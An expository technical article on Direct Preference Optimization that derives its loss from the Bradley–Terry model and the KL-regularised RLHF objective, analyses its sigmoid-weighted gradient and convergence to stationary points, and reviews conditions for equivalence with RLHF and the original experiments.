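# Direct Preference Optimization: its objective, its gradient, and what is proved about convergence to stationary points

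## Learning from preferences, and the optimisation terms needed

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. It appeared in May 2023 as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a separate model of what people prefer and then trains the language model against it. DPO trains the language model on the judgements directly, by lowering a single loss, a number that measures how badly the language model accounts for them. Analysing mathematically whether this training reaches a useful result requires the statistical model behind RLHF and some standard terms from optimisation.

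### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model receives a prompt x, such as a question, and produces a response y. Both are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model draws one token at a time from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

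Researchers call π a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing an action in a given state. Here the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. The symbol θ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Before preference training, developers usually train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference policy π_ref. Preference training starts from π_ref, which is also the theory's baseline for measuring all later change.

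The data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts an apology with a new deadline. The rejected one tells the student to give being busy as an excuse and adds that professors have to deal with it. The dataset records which response was preferred, but not by how much.

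### Fitting a reward to comparisons

To get from wins and losses to a quantity that a model can maximise, RLHF assumes that every response has a reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality. A labeller perceives this reward plus a random error and picks whichever response then looks better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve common in the study of consumer choice, the probability of each outcome takes a simple form:

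P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. This model of preferences is called the Bradley–Terry model. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance.

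The assumption is stronger than it may look, and real labellers' preferences may not satisfy it. Giving each response one number rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The assumption also determines some win rates from others: if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time.

The first stage of RLHF fits r by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function under which the recorded outcomes were most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the average of

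−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

over the pairs. An average over the finite dataset is an empirical loss. An average over the true distribution of prompts, pairs and labels is a population loss. Training can only compute the empirical one, while many theorems concern the population one.

This loss depends on rewards only through differences between two responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves those differences unchanged. For example, rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Zeng and colleagues therefore note that the likelihood generally has no unique maximiser, and that fixing the reward of one reference response restores uniqueness. This works only if comparisons connect the remaining responses to the reference response, directly or through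 a chain. If labellers compared A with B and C with D but never compared responses across the two pairs, the data cannot determine the rewards of A and B relative to those of C and D.

### Maximising the reward without straying

The second stage of RLHF holds the fitted reward fixed and trains the policy to solve

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts x and over responses y that π itself generates. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over prompts. For one prompt it equals the sum over responses of π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. (Zeng and colleagues call this direction of the divergence "forward"; many other papers call the same quantity "reverse".) The coefficient β > 0 sets the price of departing from the reference policy. Some such price is prudent,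 because the reward is an estimate from limited comparisons, and a policy that pursues it far from those comparisons may exploit its errors.

A case with two responses shows the trade. Let π_ref give each a probability of one half, let their rewards be 1 and 0, and let p be the probability that the trained policy gives to the better one. The objective is

p − β[p log 2p + (1 − p) log 2(1 − p)]

and setting its derivative to zero gives log(p/(1 − p)) = 1/β, or p = σ(1/β). With β = 1 the best policy picks the better response 73% of the time. With β = 10 it barely moves, to 52%, and with β = 0.1 it picks the better response almost always. The general problem also has a closed-form solution, from which the derivation of DPO starts.

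The undetermined amount c(x) raises every policy's expected reward equally, so the best policy is the same whichever version of the reward the first stage returned.

Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, divides the classic pipeline into collecting preference pairs, training the reward model, and optimising the policy with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). The last step is more awkward than fitting the reward model because its objective averages over the policy's own responses rather than a fixed dataset. The distribution of responses shifts whenever the policy changes, so the algorithm must keep generating new text.

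### Three classes of policy

Provable results about training depend heavily on how the parameters θ determine the probabilities. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) write the common cases as a softmax in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. A function f_θ(x, y) scores each response y to x, and π_θ(y|x) equals exp f_θ(x, y) divided by the sum of exp f_θ(x, y′) over all responses y′ to x.

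- A *tabular* policy has a separate free score, or logit, for every prompt and response. Logits of log 3 and 0 for two responses give probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.
- A *log-linear* policy has the score θ·ψ(x, y), where ψ is a fixed list of features. With a single feature equal to 1 for polite responses and 0 for rude ones, θ = 2 makes a polite response e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as a rude one.
- A *neural* policy computes the score with a neural network. Every large language model is an example.

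Tabular policies are mainly a theoretical device, since they need a separate logit for every response to every prompt. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ responses of exactly ten tokens. Tabular policies are useful in theory because the class can approach any policy. Log-linear and neural classes may not contain the policy or reward that theorists are trying to recover. A problem is called misspecified when the class lacks that target and realisable when it contains it.

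For a log-linear policy, the softmax denominator cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, leaving log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x) = θ·(ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂)), which is linear in θ. The same holds for a tabular policy, which is a log-linear policy with a separate on-off feature for each prompt-response pair. For neural policies, the difference in log-probabilities is generally not linear in the parameters, and this nonlinearity affects much of the theory.

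The choice of parameters matters even when two classes contain much the same policies. Expected reward for a single prompt is linear in the probabilities but neither convex nor concave in the logits. Agarwal and colleagues separately treat a "direct" parameterisation, in which the parameters are the probabilities themselves. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses the logit version, which is what "tabular" usually means in work on softmax policies.

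### Gradient descent and stationary points

Let f(θ) be a loss to minimise. (Maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative.) The gradient ∇f(θ) collects the slopes of f in each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇f(θₖ)

where α is the step size. For f(t) = t² the slope is 2t, so with α = 0.1 each step multiplies t by 0.8, and t shrinks towards the minimum at zero.

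Computing the full gradient on a large dataset is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient on one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, which equals the full gradient on average. Suppose f is the average of (t − 1)² and (t + 1)². Its minimum is at t = 0, but the two examples have slopes of −2 and +2 there, so SGD on one example at a time with a constant step size does not converge. This is why convergence theorems for SGD usually assume a shrinking step size.

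A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero. The function cos t is stationary at its peaks as well as its troughs, so a stationary point need not be a minimum. Functions of several variables can also have saddle points, stationary points that are a minimum along one direction and a maximum along another. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, reports that under suitable regularity conditions, with probability one, gradient descent from a random start with a small enough constant step does not converge to a saddle that has a direction of strictly negative curvature. The result does not bound how long gradient descent takes to escape such a saddle.

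A finite run does not in general reach a gradient of exactly zero, so theorems use ε-stationary points, where the norm (length) of the gradient is at most ε. For t², these are the points with |t| ≤ ε/2.

### What smoothness, convexity and the PL condition guarantee

A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters move. For example, t² is 2-smooth and cos t is 1-smooth. The function t⁴ is not smooth on the whole line, because its curvature 12t² grows without limit, but it is 12-smooth between −1 and 1. Smoothness means that the slope at the start of a step stays roughly right throughout the step. With step size α = 1/L, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L).

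That inequality bounds the gradient norm if the loss can never fall below some value f_low. The decreases then total at most f(θ₀) − f_low, so after K steps the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most 2L(f(θ₀) − f_low)/K. Reaching an ε-stationary point therefore takes at most a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². This result does not determine which stationary point is reached or guarantee that the parameters converge. Weissmann states that, in general, the iterates need not have a limit.

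Convexity adds information about the whole function. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph; t² and t⁴ are convex, cos t is not. Equivalently, for differentiable functions, every tangent lies on or below the graph:

f(φ) ≥ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·(φ − θ) for all θ and φ

If f is convex and differentiable and ∇f(θ) = 0, then f(φ) ≥ f(θ) for every φ, so every stationary point is a global minimum. If f is also L-smooth and has a minimiser θ*, gradient descent from θ₀ with step size 1/L brings f within L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(2k) of its minimum after k steps.

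The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition relates the gradient to the loss directly. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, everywhere,

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f*)

where f* is the lowest loss. At a stationary point the left side is zero, so the loss must equal f*. At an ε-stationary point the loss is within ε²/(2μ) of f*. The rate takes one more line. Each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L), which is now at least μ/L times the remaining gap, so k steps shrink the gap by a factor of (1 − μ/L)^k or better. Optimisers call this a linear rate; it is a geometric decay.

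PL does not require convexity. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give the example t² + 3 sin²t, which is not convex but satisfies PL with μ = 1/32. Convexity does not imply PL either. The function t⁴ is convex, but PL would require 8t² ≥ μ for some fixed μ > 0, which fails near zero. Gradient descent on t⁴ becomes very slow as it approaches the minimum.

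| Assumptions on the loss | Gradient descent | SGD, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, bounded below | smallest squared gradient norm falls as 1/K | the same quantity falls as log K/√K |
| Smooth, convex, has a minimiser | gap to lowest loss falls as 1/K | gap for an average of the iterates falls as log K/√K |
| Smooth, PL, has a minimiser | gap shrinks by a factor 1 − μ/L or better per step | gap falls as 1/K |

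The results in the SGD column assume suitably bounded gradient noise and step sizes that shrink at the right rate. Weissmann proves the first two, and Karimi and colleagues prove the third. With a constant step size under PL, SGD converges geometrically at first, then stalls at an error level proportional to the step size.

The guarantees in the lower rows are hard to establish for neural networks. Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have stationary points that are not optimal, which rules out PL over the whole parameter space. Without further assumptions, only the guarantee in the first row applies.

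### When a small gradient misleads

A small gradient is therefore weak evidence by itself that a policy is good. For example, a softmax policy might choose between two responses to one prompt, with rewards 1 and 0, and be trained to maximise expected reward with no KL penalty. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives the derivative of expected reward with respect to a response's logit as the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. If the better response has a probability of one in a million, both derivatives are about a millionth in size, so the policy is very nearly stationary even though its expected reward is close to the minimum.

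Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by adding a penalty that grows without bound as any response's probability approaches zero. With this penalty, a sufficiently small gradient implies near-optimal reward, up to an error that depends on the penalty's weight and on how well the starting states cover the states an optimal policy visits.

A different problem arises when the function has no minimum. The function exp(−t) is convex, and for t ≥ 0 it is 1-smooth. Its slope, −exp(−t), is never zero, so the guarantee that every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum holds only vacuously. Yet every t beyond log(1/ε) is ε-stationary. Gradient descent from t = 0 with step size 1 reaches about t = 6.9 after a thousand steps and about 13.8 after a million. The loss approaches its lower limit of zero, but t grows without bound.

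PL fails for this function too, because no μ > 0 satisfies exp(−t) ≥ 2μ for every t. It does hold for t between 0 and T, with μ = exp(−T)/2, which tends to 0 as T grows. Karimi and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, the standard method for fitting yes-or-no outcomes. Its loss is built from terms of the form log(1 + exp(−t)) and satisfies PL on any closed and bounded set, so gradient descent converges geometrically provided the parameters stay bounded.

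## The DPO objective of 2023 and the conditions for its equivalence to RLHF

The second stage of RLHF has an exact solution that is easy to write down but impractical to compute. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of its best policy. They then fitted that policy directly to the preference data, which made the second stage unnecessary.

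### The best policy for a given reward

Fix a prompt x and a reward r. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so the RLHF objective is a single average over responses y drawn from π:

J(π) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Writing r as β log exp(r/β) moves the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator is the reference probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β), which is larger for responses with higher rewards. These products do not generally sum to 1. Their total is

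Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on π, so π* is the only maximiser, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z(x). This argument assumes that π can be any distribution over responses, but a class of policies with limited parameters may not contain π*.

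The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

### From the best policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

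P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

The right-hand side contains no reward model, only probabilities that a language model can supply. To obtain the DPO loss, Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the trainable policy π_θ and apply maximum likelihood, as in the first stage of RLHF. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

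L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward for y. The difference inside the sigmoid is the margin m, so a pair's loss is −log σ(m). Equivalently, m = βh, where h is the difference between the two log-ratios. Training usually starts with π_θ = π_ref, where every margin is 0 and every pair's loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. A margin of 1 lowers the loss to 0.313, and a margin of −1 raises it to 1.313.

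The DPO loss is the reward-fitting loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of a separate reward model. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair and no newly generated text. The two from the reference policy never change, so developers can calculate them once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half.

π_θ is already the best policy for the reward it defines, so no reinforcement learning is needed afterward. Substituting r = β log(π_θ/π_ref) into the formula for π* gives Z(x) = 1 and returns π_θ.

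The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses. In the Plackett–Luce model, a labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to exp r, then picks again from the remaining responses until none are left. Z(x) cancels in the probability of each pick. With two responses, the resulting loss is the pairwise one.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0 and −1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The formula for π* then gives the following values.

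| Response | Reward | π* at β = 1 | Implicit reward at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 | Implicit reward at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.867 | 0.478 |
| B | 0 | 0.245 | −0.309 | 0.117 | −0.522 |
| C | −1 | 0.090 | −1.309 | 0.016 | −1.522 |

The implicit rewards differ from the true ones by a constant, β log Z, which is 0.309 at β = 1 and 0.522 at β = 0.5. This constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so in both cases the margins are exactly right, at 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The sigmoid turns these margins into probabilities of 73%, 73% and 88%, which are the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the true rewards.

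Changing β changes the policy but not the win rates it implies. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward corresponds to a policy further from the reference. At β = 0.5, the best policy produces A about 7.4 times as often as B, although labellers prefer A to B by only 2.7 to 1.

If the three pairs are equally common, the population loss falls from 0.693 at the reference policy to 0.510 at π*. No policy can achieve a lower loss, because labellers sometimes choose the worse response and no policy can predict when. With β = 1, moving from the reference policy to π* raises the RLHF objective from 0 to 0.309. A policy that always answered A would score 1 − log 3 ≈ −0.099 on this objective, below the reference policy's score of 0.

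### What the log-ratio form can represent

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict which rewards DPO can fit, provided that the policy is unrestricted. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards are interchangeable in both stages of RLHF, so DPO needs to represent only one member of each equivalence class.

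Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that if β > 0 and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, every equivalence class of rewards contains one of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. The proof takes any reward r in the class and subtracts β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. By the rearranged formula above, the result is β log(π*/π_ref).

Each class contains only one log-ratio reward. If the log-ratio rewards of π and π′ differed by f(x), then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every y. Both sets of probabilities must sum to 1, so f(x) = 0 and the policies are the same. This requirement therefore fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

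Zeng and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent, using an example in which the assumption about the reference policy matters. The reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each and a third response a probability of zero. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. Any policy that sometimes produces the first response and never produces the second has a DPO loss of zero, even if it produces the third 99% of the time. A policy trained with RLHF would never produce the third response, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

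Zeng and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the step in the derivation that replaces π* with π_θ, which drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward. However, if the policy is unrestricted and the reference gives every response positive probability, as a softmax policy does, then every policy with all-positive probabilities is optimal for its own implicit reward, and the requirement excludes none of them. The example still shows a problem with the data, which contain no comparison involving the third response.

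### Four conditions for equivalence

Theorem 1 concerns which rewards a policy can express, not which policy training will find. Minimising the DPO loss produces the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for the labellers' true reward if four conditions hold:

1. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward r*.
2. The policy class contains π*, the best policy for r*.
3. For every prompt, the compared pairs connect all the responses, directly or through a chain.
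4. Training reaches the global minimum of the population loss.

To see why these suffice, suppose labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and let m be the policy's margin for y₁ over y₂. The pair's expected loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

and its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(m) = p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means that m equals r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂). The policy π* has the right margin for every pair at once, so if the class contains π*, any policy at the global minimum has the right margin for every compared pair. Adding margins along chains of comparisons gives the right difference between any two responses. The implicit reward then matches r* up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, and by the uniqueness result the policy is π*.

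The theoretical results on DPO since late 2023 each relax or test at least one of these conditions.

If labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, no reward r* explains them, and it is unclear which policy the methods should recover. DPO and two-stage RLHF can still agree, since both fit the same model to the same data. A lemma in *RLHF and IIA* (2023) states that if the reward-fitting loss has a minimiser, the two methods have the same optimal policy. This equivalence is weaker because both methods may arrive at the same poor policy. A finite dataset also does not guarantee that the minimiser exists.

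When the policy class is restricted, DPO and RLHF can produce different policies even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO lowers the expected reward, while two-stage RLHF would raise it.

Missing comparisons leave the solution undetermined. If labellers in the three-response example compare only A with B, the loss at β = 1 fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 2.7 to 1 but does not constrain the probability of C. Probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for A, B and C minimise the loss, and so do probabilities of 0.073, 0.027 and 0.900. The RLHF objective is 0.309 for the first policy and −1.54 for the second. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states the general result that a policy can treat responses outside the data arbitrarily and still minimise the population loss.

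Whether gradient descent reaches the global minimum of the DPO loss depends on the policy class and the data.

### A proposed fifth condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that the reward cannot overcome the KL penalty.

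DPO and RLHF can agree even when the proposed condition fails. Suppose responses A and B have rewards 1 and 0, β = 1, and the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.1. Labellers prefer A 73% of the time, but the RLHF optimum gives A a probability of only 0.23. That policy's margin is log(0.232/0.768) − log(0.1/0.9) = 1, which equals the difference in reward, so the population DPO loss has its minimum at the same policy.

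The proof by Yang and colleagues reaches a different conclusion because it assumes that each pair always has the same label. Raising the preferred response's margin above its value at π* then always lowers that pair's loss. But this is equally true when their condition holds, so the argument cannot show that the condition determines whether equivalence holds. They also concede in their appendix that substituting π* into the Bradley–Terry model is valid whether or not their condition holds. The problem in their proof's setting is the one-sided labels, which already violate the Bradley–Terry condition for finite rewards.

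Their condition does usefully identify when the policy that is optimal under both methods will still favour responses that people reject. Yang and colleagues trained from three deliberately misaligned reference policies and measured results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with a baseline's. DPO's length-adjusted win rate was 15% to 17%, and that of their constrained alternative was 24% to 28%. The alternative adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards ranking preferred responses higher, so its advantage comes from optimising a different objective.

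### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The 2023 paper's most controlled test used GPT-2-large to continue the openings of film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set, and the classifier chose the winner of each pair. Across 22 training runs covering several methods and settings, they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

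That version of PPO had no reward-model error, and an exact solution of the RLHF problem would have given the highest possible reward for its KL divergence. Its shortfall must therefore have come from imperfect optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that noisy gradient estimates were one cause. PPO's estimates can be very noisy unless β log Z(x) is subtracted from the reward. Subtracting it leaves the best policy unchanged, but PPO implementations have to approximate it. However, the experiment did not directly test the equivalence result, because the continuation with the higher score always won, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the other would sometimes win.

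The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the model's summaries against human-written ones, and DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, the least random setting. Human raters who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 67% of these comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

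The dialogue experiment used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. No suitable fine-tuned model existed, so the researchers made a reference policy by training on the preferred responses alone. DPO improved on the preferred responses in the test data, as evaluated by GPT-4. It roughly matched a method that samples 128 responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, which takes much more computation. The experiment provides little evidence about PPO because the researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the untuned Pythia model. They used the 128-sample method as a rough stand-in for PPO.

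Later evidence has been less favourable to DPO. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a comparison on the same dialogue dataset in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties.

DPO is still used as one step in longer training pipelines. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, applied it after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and reported gains at each stage. But the leading 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* rely mainly on reinforcement learning and on distilling several specialist models into one.

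## The gradient and its sigmoid weight

The gradient of the loss determines which pairs DPO emphasises and how training slows down. For a single pair, the gradient is a direction that separates the two responses, scaled by a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the policy learns the pair.

### Deriving the gradient

One pair's loss is −log σ(m), and the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors. The first is the derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin, which is −(1 − σ(m)), or −σ(−m). The second is the gradient of the margin itself. The reference policy's log-probabilities are constants, so only the trained policy contributes:

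∇m = β(∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))

The gradient of the pair's loss is the product:

−β σ(−m) (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. A small enough step on one pair increases the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, although both may fall or both may rise.

This formula appears in the main text of Rafailov and colleagues. A version of their appendix swaps the two responses and gets a weight of σ(m), which would emphasise pairs that the policy already orders correctly. *P²-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that take images as input, derives the gradient separately and gets the same formula as the main text.

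Under the Bradley–Terry model with the policy's implicit reward, σ(m) is the probability of the recorded label, so the weight σ(−m) is the probability of the opposite label.

| Margin m | Predicted probability of the label | Weight σ(−m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

When training starts from the reference policy, every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. This is true even for pairs where the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, because the margin measures only change from the reference. The weight cannot exceed 1, so no pair's weight can more than double from its starting value.

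### Training without the weight

The reference policy appears in the gradient only inside the sigmoid weight. Without this weight, training would push apart the log-probabilities of the two responses in every pair with equal strength, however far the policy had moved from the reference, and β would only rescale the step.

Rafailov and colleagues report that unlikelihood training, an unweighted method, can make a language model degenerate. It raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) directly. In the two samples they print from the Reddit summarisation task, the output soon becomes the word "when" repeated. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless, but kept it in the film-review experiment, where they tried coefficients from 0.05 to 1 on the rejected term.

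Rafailov et al. attribute the collapse to the unconstrained push against rejected responses. A log-probability cannot rise above 0 but can fall without limit, so the unweighted loss keeps improving as the rejected response becomes less likely, whatever happens to the rest of the distribution. But the experiment does not show that the weight must be a sigmoid. Removing the weight also removes the reference policy, and some other weight that fades as a pair moves away from the reference might also have prevented the collapse.

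Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, studied a loss that maximises the predicted probability of the label instead of its logarithm. With d = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), the weight in their gradient is σ(d)σ(−d), so the pairs that the policy gets most wrong contribute little to the gradient. At d = −5 this weight is 0.0066, whereas a weight of σ(−d) would be 0.993. They found that DPO converged faster than their loss, and proposed starting with the σ(−d) weight and switching to their loss later.

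### The two roles of β

The coefficient on a pair's direction is βσ(−βh), where h is the difference of log-ratios. The β in front scales the step, and the β inside the sigmoid sets how quickly the weight falls as h grows. Raising β increases both factors when h is negative, but when h is positive it increases the first and decreases the sigmoid.

| β | h = −10 | h = 0 | h = 10 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
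| 0.01 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 | 0.0045 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.250 | 0.0033 | 0.00002 |

For a fixed h > 0, let z = βh, so the coefficient is z/(h(1 + e^z)). Setting its derivative with respect to z to zero gives e^z(z − 1) = 1, so the coefficient peaks at z ≈ 1.28, where it is about 0.28/h. At h = 10, the peak is at β ≈ 0.13, and raising β further makes the coefficient smaller. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

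Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, describe the second role of β as a filter, because a larger β strengthens the gradient on misordered pairs and nearly removes pairs the policy already separates well. They use this to explain earlier results on how the best β depends on the data. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 33% on pairs with a small reward gap and rose from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large one.

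The explanation applies less directly to DPO than to SimPO, the method Fan and colleagues analysed. SimPO has no reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token as its reward, so pairs start training with different margins and β filters them from the first step. Under DPO, all pairs start at h = 0, so filtering begins only as their margins spread out.

A small β also slows the growth of m. One factor of β comes from the gradient and another from m = βh, so at the same learning rate, margins initially grow 100 times more slowly with β = 0.1 than with β = 1. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, note that with a smaller β, the parameters must move further to achieve the same reduction in loss, so this slower growth is consistent with the larger policy changes that a small β is supposed to allow.

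### One pair in isolation

The slowdown is easiest to calculate under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The parameters then move continuously with velocity −∇f. Consider a tabular policy with two responses and one pair whose label never changes. The two logits receive equal and opposite gradients, so h grows at the rate 2βσ(−βh). Absorbing the factor of 2 into the unit of time gives

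dh/dt = β/(1 + exp(βh))

With u = exp(βh), this becomes du/dt = β²u/(1 + u), or (1 + 1/u) du = β² dt. Integrating from h = 0, where u = 1, gives

u + ln u = 1 + β²t

For large t, u is close to β²t, so m = ln u grows only as the logarithm of time. The margin m reaches 2 when β²t ≈ 8.4, 5 when β²t ≈ 152, and 10 when β²t ≈ 22,000. Each further unit of margin eventually takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The weight falls roughly as 1/(β²t) but never reaches zero, so the margin has no upper limit and the loss has no minimum.

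A different weight changes this behaviour. IPO, or identity preference optimisation, replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error that is smallest at h = 1/(2τ), where τ is its regularisation coefficient. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solve the flow for both methods. For a version of IPO with the loss (τh − ½)², the equation is

dh/dt = τ − 2τ²h

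The right-hand side is linear in h. It is zero at h = 1/(2τ) and negative above that, so a margin above this value shrinks toward it. If h starts at zero, then h = (1 − exp(−2τ²t))/(2τ), which converges exponentially to 1/(2τ). With β = τ = 0.1, the margins under the two methods are almost equal at first and then separate.

| Time t | h under DPO | DPO weight | h under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 0.39 | 4.3 |
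| 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 0.010 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 92.1 | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

Xu and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with both coefficients set to 0.1. After 2,000 steps, the log-probability margin was 1,540 under DPO, while under IPO it fluctuated around the predicted value of 5. In six further models, DPO's margins reached 204 to 629 and IPO's stayed near 5. The IPO prediction was less accurate on other datasets. The final margin was about 0 on a larger set of mathematics problems and 1.1 on programming problems.

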